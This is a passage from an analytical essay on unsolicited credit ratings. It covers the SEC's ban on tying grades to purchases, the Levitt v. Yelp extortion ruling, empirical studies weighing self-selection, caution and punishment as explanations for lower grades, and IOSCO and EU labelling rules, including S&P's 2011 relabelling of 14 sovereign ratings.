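An agency breaks the rule if it lets the issuer's purchases change the grade. The rule covers offers as well as threats, and it applies whether the issuer has refused to buy the rating itself or some other product. It would apply to an agency that marked down a company for refusing to buy a financial strength rating, even though the company had bought a bond rating. This version of the Hannover Re story best fits McDaniel's evidence.

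### Why the motive is hard to prove

The phrase Haas reported, "could have a positive impact," has two natural readings. If the Moody's official meant that analysts would rate a customer more generously, the same remark today would be an illegal offer. But a company that pays for a rating normally also shows the analysts its confidential plans and reserves, and if these are better than outsiders had assumed, the grade can legitimately rise.

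The rule also holds an agency to its own methods, which leave room for judgement. If a rating committee could reasonably give an insurer either A3 or Baa1, and chooses Baa1 because the insurer has refused to pay, it has broken the rule, but its written reasons may look sound. The SEC cannot rely on arguing that A3 was the better grade, because the 2006 act forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. It would need a witness or an incriminating message. Agencies keep fee negotiations away from analysts, so such a message is unlikely to exist, either because the separation works or because employees are careful about what they write.

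Comparing the insurer with similar companies that paid would help, but no two companies are identical, and the ones that paid may also have disclosed more. Coercion is even harder to detect when an issuer pays out of fear, because the agency never has to lower the issuer's rating.

The SEC appears never to have brought a case under Rule 17g-6, but it has punished agencies for related conduct that is easier to prove. Another SEC rule bars people who help determine ratings from taking part in sales and marketing. The SEC fined Morningstar Credit Ratings $3.5 million in 2020 and S&P $20 million in 2022 for breaking that rule. It had to show that analysts had taken part in sales and marketing, but not that anyone had changed a rating to reward or punish a customer.

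The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence about how often coercion happens. The ban may still have changed behaviour, since a rating agency official who made the same remark to a finance chief today would create evidence against the agency. The Colorado judges had protected published opinions even if the motive was spite, but they had not considered an explicit threat. The new law gave the SEC a way to punish such a threat before any rating appeared.

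### Raters outside the law: *Levitt v. Yelp*

Rule 17g-6 applies only to registered credit rating agencies. Other certifiers are subject to general laws, such as those on fraud and extortion, but a 2014 case shows that extortion law may do little to help the businesses they rate.

Yelp publishes customers' reviews of local businesses and sells advertising to the same businesses. Several owners sued, alleging that Yelp had used its control over the reviews to force them to advertise. Boris Levitt, who restored furniture, said that most of his five-star reviews disappeared within days after he refused to buy advertising. Tracy Chan, a dentist, said that her good reviews vanished after she declined to advertise, came back when she signed up, and vanished again when she cancelled. The owners also accused Yelp of writing bad reviews itself. Yelp denied manipulating reviews and said that software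 selected which ones to display.

A trial judge dismissed the suit, and in September 2014 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal. As in the Jefferson County case, the judges assumed at this stage that the facts the owners had properly alleged were true.

The judges explained that a threat to cause economic loss is not always extortion, because businesses make such threats whenever they bargain. A supplier may threaten to stop deliveries unless the customer pays more. The threat becomes extortion if the victim already had a right to be free of the harm, or if the person making it had no right to charge for what they were selling. Chan had no right to have good reviews appear on Yelp's website, and Yelp was entitled to sell advertising. Even if Yelp had removed her reviews to make her pay, this would have been "at most, hard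 bargaining".

The claim that Yelp had invented bad reviews was potentially more serious, but the owners had not alleged enough facts to make it plausible. The judges called extortion "an exceedingly narrow concept" in economic disputes, but said they were not ruling out every other legal claim against the conduct the owners described.

By the same reasoning, Hannover Re would probably have lost an extortion case over the alleged offer, because it had no right to a good grade from Moody's and Moody's was entitled to charge for ratings. Section 15E(i) fills this gap for credit ratings by making it unlawful to tie a grade to a purchase, even though the issuer has no right to the grade. Certifiers in other fields can still be sued for fraud or defamation if they publish something false. But if a certifier only treats paying customers more favorably, a business that refuses to pay may have no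 remedy unless a contract or another law gives it one.

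## Why unsolicited ratings are lower (2003–2021)

From 2003, economists looked beyond single disputes such as Hannover Re's and compared solicited and unsolicited ratings across large groups of issuers. Most found that unsolicited ratings were lower even among issuers with similar finances, though they disagreed about why. Governments were an exception, with unsolicited ratings higher than solicited ones.

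### Self-selection, caution and punishment

According to the self-selection hypothesis, weaker issuers choose not to request ratings because they expect poor grades and have little reason to pay for them. Zhao, Moreira and Wang (2021), in *Is solicitation status related to rating conservatism and rating quality?*, use Bayes' rule to show that even an unbiased agency should treat a company's decision not to request a rating as a negative sign.

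Suppose half of all firms are sound, and 80 per cent of the sound firms request a rating but only 40 per cent of the weak ones do. Two thirds of the firms that request a rating are then sound, compared with one quarter of the firms that don't. If two firms publish identical accounts, the agency has an honest reason to give a lower rating to the one that didn't request it.

Another explanation is that the agency knows less about an issuer that hasn't requested a rating, and so rates it cautiously. Missing information alone would not lower the average rating, because an agency working from public documents should rate too high about as often as too low. The agency must also be more worried about overrating issuers than underrating them. This is plausible, since a default by a highly rated company embarrasses the agency, while few people notice when a sound company is rated one notch too low.

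The punishment hypothesis is that the agency gives issuers who do not pay lower ratings than it believes they deserve. Researchers often call this behaviour "strategic", but some of them use the same word for caution. Alternatively, the agency may rate non-payers accurately and inflate the ratings of issuers who pay. A comparison between the two groups would show the same gap either way.

The three explanations lead to different predictions:

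| Explanation | Gap among issuers with similar finances | Later defaults at the same grade | When the gap should close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Shrinks, and disappears if researchers can also allow for hidden weaknesses | Equal | When the issuer's true condition improves |
| Caution | Remains | Fewer among unsolicited issuers | When the issuer shows the agency its private information, even if it pays nothing |
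| Punishment | Remains | Fewer among unsolicited issuers | When the issuer pays, even if it reveals nothing new |

Caution and punishment have the same entries in the two middle columns, which cover the two tests researchers have mostly used. The last column distinguishes the two explanations, but using it requires information that agencies rarely publish.

### Comparing grades among similar issuers

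To compare grades, researchers convert the letters into numbers and estimate an equation such as

grade = a + b × unsolicited + c × finances + error,

where "unsolicited" equals 1 for an unsolicited rating and 0 for a solicited one, and "finances" stands for a list of measures such as size, profit and debt. If higher numbers mean better grades and b is −1, an unsolicited rating is one notch lower than a solicited rating of an issuer whose other figures match.

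The equation can adjust only for what researchers can observe. If a company doesn't request a rating because it knows its largest customer is about to leave, its published accounts may still look healthy, and b will wrongly include the effect of the hidden problem. A common remedy, devised by the economist James Heckman, is to first estimate how likely each company was to request a rating, given characteristics such as its size and profits. Researchers then add a term to the grade equation that reflects how surprising the company's choice was, because a large, profitable company that unexpectedly didn't request a rating may know of a problem that its accounts don't show.

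This correction works best when some factor affects a company's decision to request a rating but not the rating itself. Such a factor is hard to find, because size and profit affect both. Without one, the result depends heavily on assumptions about the error terms in the equations.

Poon's 2003 study, the first to examine the dispute with data of this kind, found that S&P's unsolicited ratings were lower than its solicited ones and that issuers that had not requested ratings were financially weaker. Self-selection could explain the difference in the full sample of 265 firms, but not among the Japanese firms, whose unsolicited ratings remained lower after Poon controlled for their finances and the risk of lending in Japan.

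Poon and Chan (2010), in *Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings*, later studied S&P's ratings of non-financial companies around the world from 1998 to 2003. Larger and more profitable firms were more likely to seek a rating, and firms with more debt or more room to grow were less likely to. Worried about errors in Heckman's method, Poon and Chan used an alternative from the economist Jeffrey Wooldridge. They still found self-selection, but this time the unsolicited ratings stayed lower after the correction, a less favorable result for S&P.

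The two studies reach different answers even though their samples overlap in time. The later study covers more years, leaves out financial firms and uses a new method, and any of these changes might explain the difference. I would not put much weight on a corrected gap from either study alone, because the correction is meant to capture what the researchers couldn't observe.

Studies of banks have the same difficulty. Poon and Firth (2005), in *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Lower?*, examined 1,060 bank ratings, which Gibert identifies as Fitch's ratings from 2002. Banks with unsolicited ("shadow") ratings had lower grades. They were also smaller and financially weaker, which explained only part of the gap.

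Van Roy (2013), *Is There a Difference Between Solicited and Unsolicited Bank Ratings*, used one sample of banks rated by Fitch and another rated by S&P. According to Gibert, the Fitch sample consisted of Asian banks rated in 2004. Van Roy also found that unsolicited ratings were lower after adjusting for the banks' observable characteristics, and found no sign that this was because better banks chose to request ratings. Van Roy attributed the difference to the agencies' reliance on public information. This explanation fits the evidence, but ruling out self-selection does not by itself favour caution over punishment as the reason for the lower ratings.

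### Where the gap is largest

Gibert's study covers about 163,000 year-end S&P ratings from 1996 to 2016, far more than the other studies. About 13,000 of these ratings were unsolicited, and nearly nine in ten of those belonged to financial firms. Across the whole data set, unsolicited ratings were about 2.4 notches lower than solicited ones in the same country, year and sector.

Banks, other financial firms and Japanese issuers accounted for this result. When Gibert estimated separate gaps for financial firms and Japanese issuers, unsolicited ratings of other issuers were about a quarter of a notch higher than solicited ones. Among non-financial companies, the gap was more than three notches in Japan but close to zero in other countries.

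These figures do not adjust for each company's accounts. For a smaller group of mostly large, listed companies, and for sovereign governments, Gibert could make such an adjustment:

| Sector | Unsolicited minus solicited, in notches |
|---|---|
| Banks | −1.8 |
| Insurers | −1.7 |
| Industrial companies | −1.4 |
| Materials | −1.4 |
| Health care | −1.2 |
| Technology | −1.1 |
| Non-essential consumer goods and services | −0.9 |
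| Utilities | +2.2 |
| Sovereign governments | +2.1 |

The figure for utilities is uncertain because S&P had given them only 41 unsolicited ratings in the entire data set, and the company accounts Gibert needed were available for only some of the firms. In the other figures, the penalty for companies is about one to two notches, which would matter a good deal to a borrower near the bottom of investment grade.

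The Japanese results make weak issuers a less convincing explanation for the whole gap, but they do not distinguish punishment from caution. The American agencies were newcomers to Japan and wanted customers, so they may have used low ratings to punish companies that had not hired them. Their analysts may also have rated cautiously, because they may have known little about companies whose managers they had not met.

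Gibert offers share prices as further evidence for self-selection. In several sectors, companies with unsolicited ratings had lower share prices than companies with solicited ratings at the same grade. Gibert argues that if investors had thought the agency was punishing sound companies, they should have valued those companies more highly than their grades implied. The reasoning is fine, but share price is a poor measure of value because it depends on how many shares a company has issued. Gibert's prices are also in local currency, so a Japanese company's price in yen is hard to compare with a Korean company's price in won.

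### Comparing defaults at the same grade

The default test avoids the problem of hidden weaknesses by comparing how often issuers later default. In an invented example, S&P has rated 2,000 firms BB, and half of them requested the rating. Over the next five years, 40 of the 1,000 firms with solicited ratings default (4 per cent), but only 20 of the 1,000 with unsolicited ratings do (2 per cent).

The same grade has then meant twice as much risk for a solicited firm as for an unsolicited one. S&P has been harsher on firms that did not ask for a rating, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in a hundred. The simple version of self-selection does not explain the difference, because weak firms would have received grades below BB, and those rated BB should have defaulted as often as any other BB firm.

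The result does not show why S&P was harsher. An analyst may give BB to a firm that deserved BBB out of fear that documents the agency has never seen contain bad news, or to get the firm to pay. In either case, the firm has a BBB firm's low chance of default, so it lowers the default rate of the unsolicited BB group by the same amount. The 4 per cent could also be unusually high, if S&P gave some customers BB when they deserved B.

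Now suppose that 40 firms default in each group. A BB rating has then carried the same default risk in both, so if unsolicited ratings are lower on average, the firms that receive them seem to be riskier. This would be good evidence against both routine punishment and routine caution.

Equal default rates would not rule out a few vindictive decisions. If S&P had punished ten of the 1,000 firms by rating them BB, and each had a 2 per cent chance of default rather than the 4 per cent of a true BB firm, the expected number of defaults would fall by only 0.2. Equal rates would not rule out threats either, because in one economic model an agency profits from threatening low unsolicited ratings even though the ratings it publishes have no downward bias.

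An unfairly low rating can also make a company more likely to default, because the company pays more interest and may lose some of its lenders. In an extreme case, ratings lowered as punishment would cause enough defaults to look accurate.

### What happened to the issuers

Gan's 2004 study of American bond issues found no significant difference in later performance between issuers with solicited ratings and those with unsolicited ratings. Gan took this as support for self-selection, but had to infer from fees which ratings were unsolicited. Any ratings Gan misclassified would have made the two groups look more alike than they were.

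Bannier and colleagues had S&P's own labels and followed borrowers outside the United States from January 1996 to December 2006. At the same grade, those with unsolicited ratings defaulted less often, according to Gibert's summary of the study. The strength of the evidence varied by sector:

- For banks, they found strong evidence that S&P's conservatism was an important cause of the lower grades.
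- For industrial companies, conservatism might have played a part, but they could not fully reject self-selection.
- For insurers, they could not reject self-selection either, and the data were too limited to say more.

The bank result is the best evidence in this literature that an agency rated some issuers too harshly compared with others. Bannier and colleagues also found that the downward bias seemed to be larger for more opaque banks, whose condition is harder for outsiders to judge. A cautious agency would produce the same pattern, because it would leave a wider margin for error when it knew less about a bank.

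However, an agency that wanted to punish a bank might do the same, because it could more easily defend a low grade for a bank whose loans outsiders could not value than for one that published detailed accounts. I think caution is the more natural explanation because it requires no plan or concealment, but the pattern alone does not rule out punishment.

Zhao and colleagues judged Moody's more favourably for 2010 to 2017. They found 40 listed firms with unsolicited Moody's ratings and enough financial data to study. Most were European, and 31 were banks or other financial firms. They compared these with 167 firms of similar size, sector and region that had solicited ratings, then narrowed the comparison by matching firms with similar accounts. The unsolicited ratings were a little under one notch lower on average.

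Too few of these firms defaulted for an ordinary default test, so Zhao and colleagues calculated each firm's "distance to default". This is the value of the firm's assets minus its debts, divided by how much the asset value typically moves in a year. A larger number means a safer firm. For example, a firm with assets worth $120 million, debts of $100 million, and assets that typically rise or fall by $10 million a year has a distance to default of roughly 2.

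Zhao and colleagues then tested whether firms with unsolicited ratings had different distances to default, up to a year later, from firms with solicited ratings and the same Moody's grade. They found no significant difference on the main test. They concluded that Moody's had correctly identified firms with poor prospects, as the self-selection hypothesis predicts.

Their second test gave a slightly different result. They estimated how grades related to distance to default among the paying firms, then used that relationship to predict distance to default for firms with unsolicited ratings. Most of the prediction errors were not significant, but in some versions of the test the unsolicited firms were significantly safer than their grades implied. Zhao and colleagues say this also fits self-selection, but overly harsh grading by Moody's would produce the same result.

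With only 40 unsolicited firms, a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none. In the invented example, 40 firms in each group would produce about two defaults in one group and one in the other, too few to support a conclusion. Researchers can calculate distance to default for every firm in every quarter, which provides more data, but the calculation relies on share prices. A low Moody's grade could push down the share price and so make the firm look riskier.

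Zhao and colleagues also looked for signs that Moody's paid less attention to firms that hadn't hired it. Unsolicited ratings were no more likely than solicited ones to rise or fall in a later quarter. Compared with S&P and Fitch, Moody's showed no significant difference in how promptly it changed the two kinds of rating, though in some comparisons it was slightly less likely to downgrade a firm before S&P did if the rating was unsolicited. The absence of extra upgrades is weak evidence that Moody's had not been too cautious, because an overcautious agency would tend to raise its ratings as good news came out. It doesn't rule out punishment, because an agency that was punishing a firm would not have the same reason to raise its rating.

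### When other agencies have seen the books

Zhao and colleagues found that when firms had paid S&P or Fitch but not Moody's, Moody's rated them lower than the agency they had paid. Among firms that had paid both Moody's and the other agency, Moody's gave the higher rating on average.

Hidden weakness does not easily explain this. A firm that requests a rating from S&P normally shows S&P its private information, so S&P should have discovered most of the problems the firm was hiding from Moody's, yet it gave the firm a better grade. Zhao and colleagues count the comparison as support for self-selection, but it fits the other explanations at least as well. Moody's may have been cautious because it had not seen the private information, or it may have favoured firms that paid.

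Rating shopping is another possible explanation, because agencies sometimes disagree in good faith. A firm that knows Moody's has a lower opinion of it than S&P does will hire S&P and not Moody's. Moody's unsolicited rating will then be lower than S&P's, although Moody's has neither punished the firm nor marked it down for lack of information. Issuers would still have selected themselves, but based on which agency viewed them more favorably rather than how strong they were. Rating shopping would produce the same pattern in any comparison between agencies.

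### Why governments have higher unsolicited grades

Sovereign ratings do not fit a general theory that agencies use low unsolicited ratings to punish issuers. Gibert's *Selection in Unsolicited Ratings* (2017) found that Moody's unsolicited sovereign ratings between 2010 and 2015 averaged A2, while its solicited ones averaged Baa2, three notches lower. The unsolicited ratings were still about one and a half notches higher after adjusting for debt, income per person, inflation and other economic differences.

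Gibert explains the lower ratings with a model in which the agency always reports truthfully and borrowers decide whether to let it report at all. Borrowers are either safe or risky, and lenders can't tell which. The agency can pay to investigate. A safe borrower always receives a high grade, while a risky one sometimes receives a high grade and otherwise a low one.

The agency gives some unsolicited ratings because they make it better known, which lets it charge more for solicited ones. A borrower can block an unsolicited rating by buying a confidential forecast of its grade, because in the model the agency promises not to publish unsolicited ratings of borrowers that have bought forecasts. A borrower with a bad forecast can then remain unrated without lenders assuming the worst about it, because some safe borrowers are also unrated.

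A safe borrower has no use for the veto, but a risky one must weigh the forecast's price against the danger of a low public grade. Suppose a risky borrower has a 20 per cent chance of a high grade if the agency investigates, and an 80 per cent chance of a low one. If the agency gives unsolicited ratings to 10 per cent of the borrowers without forecasts, the risky borrower has only an 8 per cent chance of an unsolicited low grade, and may decide not to buy a forecast. If the agency rates 60 per cent of them, the chance rises to 48 per cent, and the forecast looks much more attractive.

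The average unsolicited grade depends on that choice:

1. If risky borrowers do not buy forecasts, some of them receive low unsolicited grades. Only safe borrowers think a solicited rating is worth the fee, so every solicited grade is high. Unsolicited ratings are lower on average.
2. If risky borrowers do buy forecasts, they escape unsolicited ratings altogether, and only safe borrowers receive them. Some risky borrowers request a rating after an encouraging forecast and get a low grade anyway. Unsolicited ratings are now higher on average.

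Gibert thinks the market for government debt resembles the second case. In that case, only an unsolicited high grade proves that a borrower is safe, so lenders should charge a government less interest if its high grade is unsolicited. Bond prices offer some support for this. Gibert estimates that governments with unsolicited Moody's ratings paid about 1.1 percentage points less interest than others with the same grade. The estimate in the 2017 version was 3.8 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

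S&P's data also suggest that ratings depend more on the kind of government than on how the agency treats it. Government borrowers with unsolicited ratings were rated about two notches higher than others in the same region and year. When Gibert controlled for each country's fixed characteristics, the difference fell to a statistically insignificant −0.2 notches. The two-notch gap seems to be a selection effect, with stronger countries in the unsolicited group.

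It is less clear that the confidential forecast explains how they got there. Nobody outside the agencies knows which governments bought forecasts. The model also needs unsolicited ratings to be common enough to frighten risky borrowers, yet in Gibert's S&P data they made up 15 per cent of ratings in finance, where unsolicited grades were lower, and under 2 per cent in government, where they were higher. (Figures for the European Union in 2012 point the other way, with more unsolicited ratings among public borrowers than among financial firms.)

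A simpler explanation may be enough for governments. Investors want a rating for every large country, and an agency can rate a rich one from its published statistics, so its government can stop paying and expect to still be rated. A poorer country trying to attract foreign lenders has more reason to pay. In 2011, S&P also relabelled several governments' existing ratings as unsolicited, so those governments had not been avoiding a rating.

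### Can selection explain the banks?

Gibert uses the same model to criticise the default test. Even if an agency is truthful, solicited and unsolicited borrowers with the same grade may differ in risk, because grades are coarse and borrowers who request ratings differ from those who don't. Then Bannier and colleagues' finding would not prove that S&P had been harsh.

The general point is right, but the model does not reproduce the result for banks. In the case where unsolicited grades are lower on average, every solicited high grade belongs to a safe borrower. Suppose 100 safe and 100 risky borrowers receive unsolicited ratings, and all the safe ones and a lucky fifth of the risky ones get high grades. Then 20 of the 120 borrowers with high unsolicited grades are risky. Unsolicited borrowers with high grades should therefore default more often than solicited ones, but Bannier and colleagues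 found the opposite.

In Gibert's model, borrowers with unsolicited ratings can be safer than others at the same grade, but only when unsolicited grades are also higher on average. That pattern may fit governments. Banks with unsolicited ratings had lower grades and fewer defaults at each grade, a combination that neither of Gibert's cases produces. Some other form of selection might produce it, but for banks the default evidence still favours caution or punishment as the explanation.

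### Data that would separate caution from punishment

Researchers would need to know separately whether each issuer paid and whether it gave the agency private information. They could then compare issuers that cooperated without paying to similar issuers that cooperated and paid. If the two groups have the same ratings, missing information explains why unsolicited ratings are lower. If the non-paying issuers still have lower ratings, and default less often than paying issuers with the same rating, the lack of payment is the more likely cause.

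Part of this comparison is possible with data from agencies that disclose separately whether a rating was solicited and whether the issuer participated. It would need many ratings over many years because defaults are rare. Issuers that cooperate without paying for a rating may also differ from those that refuse to cooperate.

Behr and Güttler (2006), in *Does the stock market react to unsolicited ratings?*, studied the share prices of firms that moved from an unsolicited S&P rating to a solicited one, which the issuer pays for. Share prices did not react to the move in general, but firms whose grade stayed the same did worse than firms whose grade rose. Behr and Güttler inferred that investors had expected an upgrade because they thought the unsolicited grades were too low. They also found that Japanese firms were less likely to be upgraded.

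When a firm requests a rating after having an unsolicited one, an upgrade has three possible causes. The firm may have asked because its business had improved, it may have given the agency reassuring private information, or its fee may have bought a better grade. To isolate the fee's effect, researchers would need firms that were already sharing private information before they began to pay. Moody's 2010 guidance would have created a period in which to observe this, because an issuer could not pay for at least a year after its first unsolicited rating. If grades rose when payments started, with no new information and no improvement in the business, it would be hard to attribute the earlier, lower grades to the agency's caution.

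The agencies' sales records could provide the most direct test of Hannover Re's accusation. They would show which issuers the sales staff had approached and when each one refused. Researchers could then compare rating changes after a refusal with changes at similar issuers the staff had not approached. Neither group would be paying, and the agency would have only public information about both, so caution should affect their ratings equally. If the issuers that had just refused were downgraded more often, that would be much stronger evidence of punishment than any of the studies has produced.

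## Rules on labelling unsolicited ratings (2004–2026)

Until about 2004, an investor who looked up a rating usually could not tell whether the issuer had asked for it. An A2 looked the same whether the analyst had questioned the finance chief or had only read the annual report. Regulators responded with labels, first through a voluntary international code and later through European law.

### The IOSCO code

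The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of securities regulators from around the world, published broad principles for rating agencies in September 2003. Some of the agencies then suggested that it write something more specific, and in December 2004 it published the *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies*.

Under the code, an agency should identify each rating that the issuer did not request and publish its policy on unsolicited ratings. It should also disclose, for every rating, whether the issuer participated. Investors could then tell whether an issuer that had not requested its rating had still talked to the analysts or had refused to. An agency need only describe the general nature of its payment arrangements, not state whether the issuer paid for a particular rating.

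The code also addresses the suspicion that agencies use ratings to punish issuers. A rating should not depend on whether the agency does business with the issuer or hopes to. Where "feasible and appropriate", the agency should tell the issuer the main reasons for the rating before publishing it, so that the issuer can correct mistakes. If it doesn't, it should tell the issuer soon afterwards and generally explain the delay.

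IOSCO's code was not law, and IOSCO could not fine anyone. The code works by "comply or explain". Each agency publishes its own code of conduct and shows how it handles each of IOSCO's provisions. If it departs from one, it has to explain why and how it still achieves the same aim. For example, an agency that rates thousands of small banks from their public accounts may decide not to contact each one before publishing, but it should say so, and might add that it corrects errors within a day. Investors and regulators then judge whether that is good enough.

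This approach is flexible, but it depends on agencies admitting when they depart from the code and on somebody reading their explanations. Agencies adopted the code quickly. Two years later Michel Prada, who chaired IOSCO's technical committee, said that many agencies, "including most of the largest", had published codes based on IOSCO's, according to Investment Executive's *IOSCO reviews implementation of code of conduct for ratings agencies*. IOSCO revised the code in May 2008, after the financial crisis had begun, and again in March 2015, by which time European agencies had to follow binding rules.

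### What European law requires on the label

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) applies to every credit rating agency registered in the EU. It defines an unsolicited rating as one that an agency assigns "other than upon request", so payment does not enter into the definition. The 2009 text already required agencies to identify unsolicited ratings as such. An amendment in 2013 rewrote the rest of the provision, Article 10(5). An agency must now state prominently, in the rating itself:

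- whether the issuer or a related party, such as the arranger of a deal, participated in the rating process;
- whether the agency had access to the issuer's accounts, management and other relevant internal documents.

The agency must also use "a clearly distinguishable different colour code" for the grade, but the wording leaves it unclear what the colour should distinguish. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies, interprets the requirement in *Disclosure and presentation of unsolicited credit ratings* (2023). ESMA says every unsolicited rating needs an identifier, such as the word "unsolicited" or a symbol, but the grade changes colour only if the issuer participated or the agency saw internal documents.

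An investor who sees a plain A can therefore assume that the issuer requested it. An A with the identifier but no special colour is based only on public information. If the A has both the identifier and the colour, the agency had more than public information, but the investor has to read the text to learn whether the issuer took part, gave the agency access to its accounts, or did both. The colour must appear in the agency's press release and on its website, but it could easily be lost when someone copies the grade into a spreadsheet.

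Other rules address limited information more directly. An agency must state prominently with every rating whether it considers the available information satisfactory. If a lack of reliable data raises serious questions about whether the agency can give a credible rating, it must not publish one and must withdraw any already published.

An agency must also tell the issuer the principal grounds for a rating or outlook at least one full working day before publication, whether or not the issuer asked to be rated. Under this rule Moody's, with only a few hours' notice of the Jefferson County sale, could not have published its "negative outlook" while the sale was under way. The delay would have spared the district, but investors would have bought the bonds without the warning. An issuer can therefore avoid an unwelcome comment during a sale by announcing the sale at the last moment.

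### Fridays for governments

The regulation gives governments extra protection. At the end of each December, an agency must publish a calendar for the next 12 months with at most three dates for unsolicited sovereign ratings and outlooks. It must also set the dates for solicited ones, but the regulation does not limit how many there are. All the dates must be Fridays, and the agency must publish after the markets close and at least an hour before they reopen, which gives investors a weekend to absorb the news.

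An agency may depart from the calendar only if another duty requires it, such as the duty to disclose a rating decision promptly, and it must explain the departure in detail. It must also review every sovereign rating at least every six months.

The cap gives governments a small incentive not to request a rating, because a government without a contract faces fewer scheduled announcements. It also weakens unsolicited ratings as a check on borrowers. If a government's finances deteriorate in the month after the year's last scheduled announcement, the agency must wait or justify an exception, and an exception will attract attention.

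### Request in Europe, payment in the United States

American rules instead require agencies to disclose how a rating was paid for. Since 2015, SEC Rule 17g-7 has required registered agencies to publish a form with each rating action stating whether the issuer or arranger paid for the rating, someone else paid, or nobody did. A separate SEC rule requires agencies to record whether each rating was solicited, but does not require them to print this on the rating.

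Many ratings should carry both kinds of disclosure. European banks may use a foreign rating for regulatory purposes if an EU-registered agency in the same group endorses it. The agency must show that the rating met standards at least as strict as most of the EU's own, including the labelling rule but not the sovereign calendar. For an endorsed American rating, an investor can find out who paid for it, who asked for it and who cooperated. These are most of the facts researchers need to tell whether low unsolicited grades reflect caution or punishment.

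ESMA is even better placed to do this research. Each year agencies must send it a list of the fees they charged each client, a list of the ratings they issued, and the proportion of those ratings that were unsolicited. It also runs a database of past ratings and how they changed.

### S&P relabels 14 governments

On 24 February 2011, S&P announced that it was converting its ratings of 14 governments to "unsolicited". The governments were Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Australia, Cambodia, India, Japan, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States. Argentina followed in April. S&P cited the new European rules, which also covered its ratings of these non-European governments because European banks used them.

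Klusak, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2016), in *Does the disclosure of unsolicited sovereign rating status affect bank ratings?*, quote the notice for the six Asia-Pacific governments. S&P explained the new label in a few phrases:

| S&P's wording | What an investor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| "we do not have rating agreements with these governments" | The label refers to the lack of a contract. The phrase leaves open whether there had ever been one. |
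| "sufficient public information of reliable quality" | S&P believed it could rate these governments from published figures. It did not mention whether officials also talked to its analysts, which the 2013 amendment would now require it to state. |
| "significant market interest in these government ratings" | This is S&P's reason for continuing to rate governments without a contract. It is the same argument about coverage that S&P had made in its 2007 policy. |

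After that, the label in S&P's announcements was the single word "unsolicited". On 10 February 2012, S&P downgraded 34 Italian financial institutions and explained that it had earlier lowered the "unsolicited long- and short-term sovereign credit ratings on the Republic of Italy". Three days later it downgraded 15 Spanish banks for a similar reason, but left out the word because Spain's rating was still solicited.

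Klusak and colleagues point out that "converting" could mean two things. The governments may once have had agreements with S&P, or at least regular contact, and then ended them. S&P soon withdrew its separate ratings of individual bonds from some of these governments, including Japan, which supports this reading. Alternatively, the ratings may have been unsolicited all along, and S&P was only now admitting it. If so, some of the most widely used ratings in the world had gone unlabelled for six years after the IOSCO code, which would suggest that comply or explain worked poorly.

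### Did the new label hurt banks?

A bank's rating depends heavily on its government's. A government in trouble may be unable to rescue its banks, and the banks usually own a lot of its bonds. Agencies therefore seldom rate a bank above its government. Klusak and colleagues, who found this in only 2.9 per cent of the cases in their data, wanted to know whether banks that paid S&P for their own ratings suffered because their governments did not pay for theirs.

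The sample covers 147 listed banks in 42 countries, with monthly data from January 2006 to January 2013. S&P relabelled the government's rating as unsolicited in 13 of the countries, and the rating remained solicited throughout in the other 29. The sample excludes the United States because its many rated banks would have dominated the results.

They measured ratings on a 58-point scale, on which a notch is worth three points. S&P's warnings of a possible change also count, with an outlook worth one point and a "watch", which signals that a change may come sooner, worth two. They then estimated whether banks in the relabelled countries fared worse after February 2011 than other banks did, allowing for differences in the banks' finances and for recent changes in each government's own rating.

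In any month after the relabelling, banks in the affected countries were more likely to receive bad news from S&P:

| S&P's action | Increase in monthly probability |
|---|---|
| Worse outlook (1 point) | 1.73 percentage points |
| Negative watch (2 points) | 0.74 percentage points |
| Downgrade of a notch or more (3 points or more) | 0.47 percentage points |

These effects are large, since S&P took a negative action on an average bank in only 3.3 per cent of months over the whole period. But most of the increase came from warnings, and about a sixth came from downgrades.

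The timing makes the result hard to interpret. The relabelling came during the European debt crisis, and Italy, Belgium and France were in the relabelled group. After the relabelling, S&P took two positive actions and 13 negative ones on the relabelled governments, compared with 17 and 24 on the others. Klusak and colleagues note that both groups contained countries affected by the crisis. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, and compared banks with similar profiles. These checks help, but S&P could have grown more worried about Italian banks for reasons that were not reflected in the banks' accounts or Italy's recent rating changes.

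It is also unclear why the label itself would have had this effect. S&P both applied the label and rated the banks, so its analysts learned nothing new from the word "unsolicited". If the governments had never had contracts, S&P had the same information after February 2011 as before. If they had recently ended their contracts, S&P may have lost access to officials and become more cautious, but then the harm came from the lost access. Klusak and colleagues say their design is valid under either reading. That is true of the comparison between banks, but only the second reading convincingly explains the result, and under that reading the disclosure rule did not cause the harm.

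The study therefore does not show that labels put investors off. Researchers could test that by examining what happened to government bond prices when S&P announced the change, before any rating had moved.

### Which way should an investor adjust?

The main argument for labels is that they let investors be more cautious about ratings based only on public documents, which are more likely to be wrong. Someone about to lend $50 million would want to know a rating's basis before relying on it. Labels also make it harder for an agency to punish issuers unnoticed, since anyone can compare its unsolicited ratings with its solicited ones.

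But a label does not show whether a grade is too high or too low, so investors may adjust in the wrong direction. If an agency has not seen the internal accounts of a bank that deserves an A, it may cautiously rate the bank A-. An investor who notices the label may then decide that the grade is unreliable and treat the bank as BBB+. The bank would lose two notches for the same missing information. This danger is realistic because Bannier and colleagues found that banks with unsolicited S&P ratings defaulted less often than other banks with the same grade, so an investor who knew this would have adjusted upwards.

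Gibert estimated that governments with unsolicited Moody's ratings paid less interest than others with the same grade, so for governments the label may be a good sign. Any stigma therefore does not attach to every unsolicited rating, and it is more likely to matter for a little-known bank than for Germany.

A stigma would also help an agency that wanted to pressure issuers. If investors distrust grades labelled unsolicited, an issuer has one more reason to pay for a rating, even if the agency has graded it fairly. Europe's separate disclosure of issuer participation reduces this pressure. An issuer can give the agency access to its accounts without requesting a rating, and the colour of its grade will show that it did, so it can reassure investors without paying for a rating.

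Labels are still better than having none, but investors also need to know how labelled grades have performed. The EU requires agencies to publish default rates for each grade every six months, broken down by region. It does not require a breakdown by solicitation status, which would let investors see whether an unsolicited BBB had been safer or riskier than a solicited BBB.

### ESG ratings from July 2026

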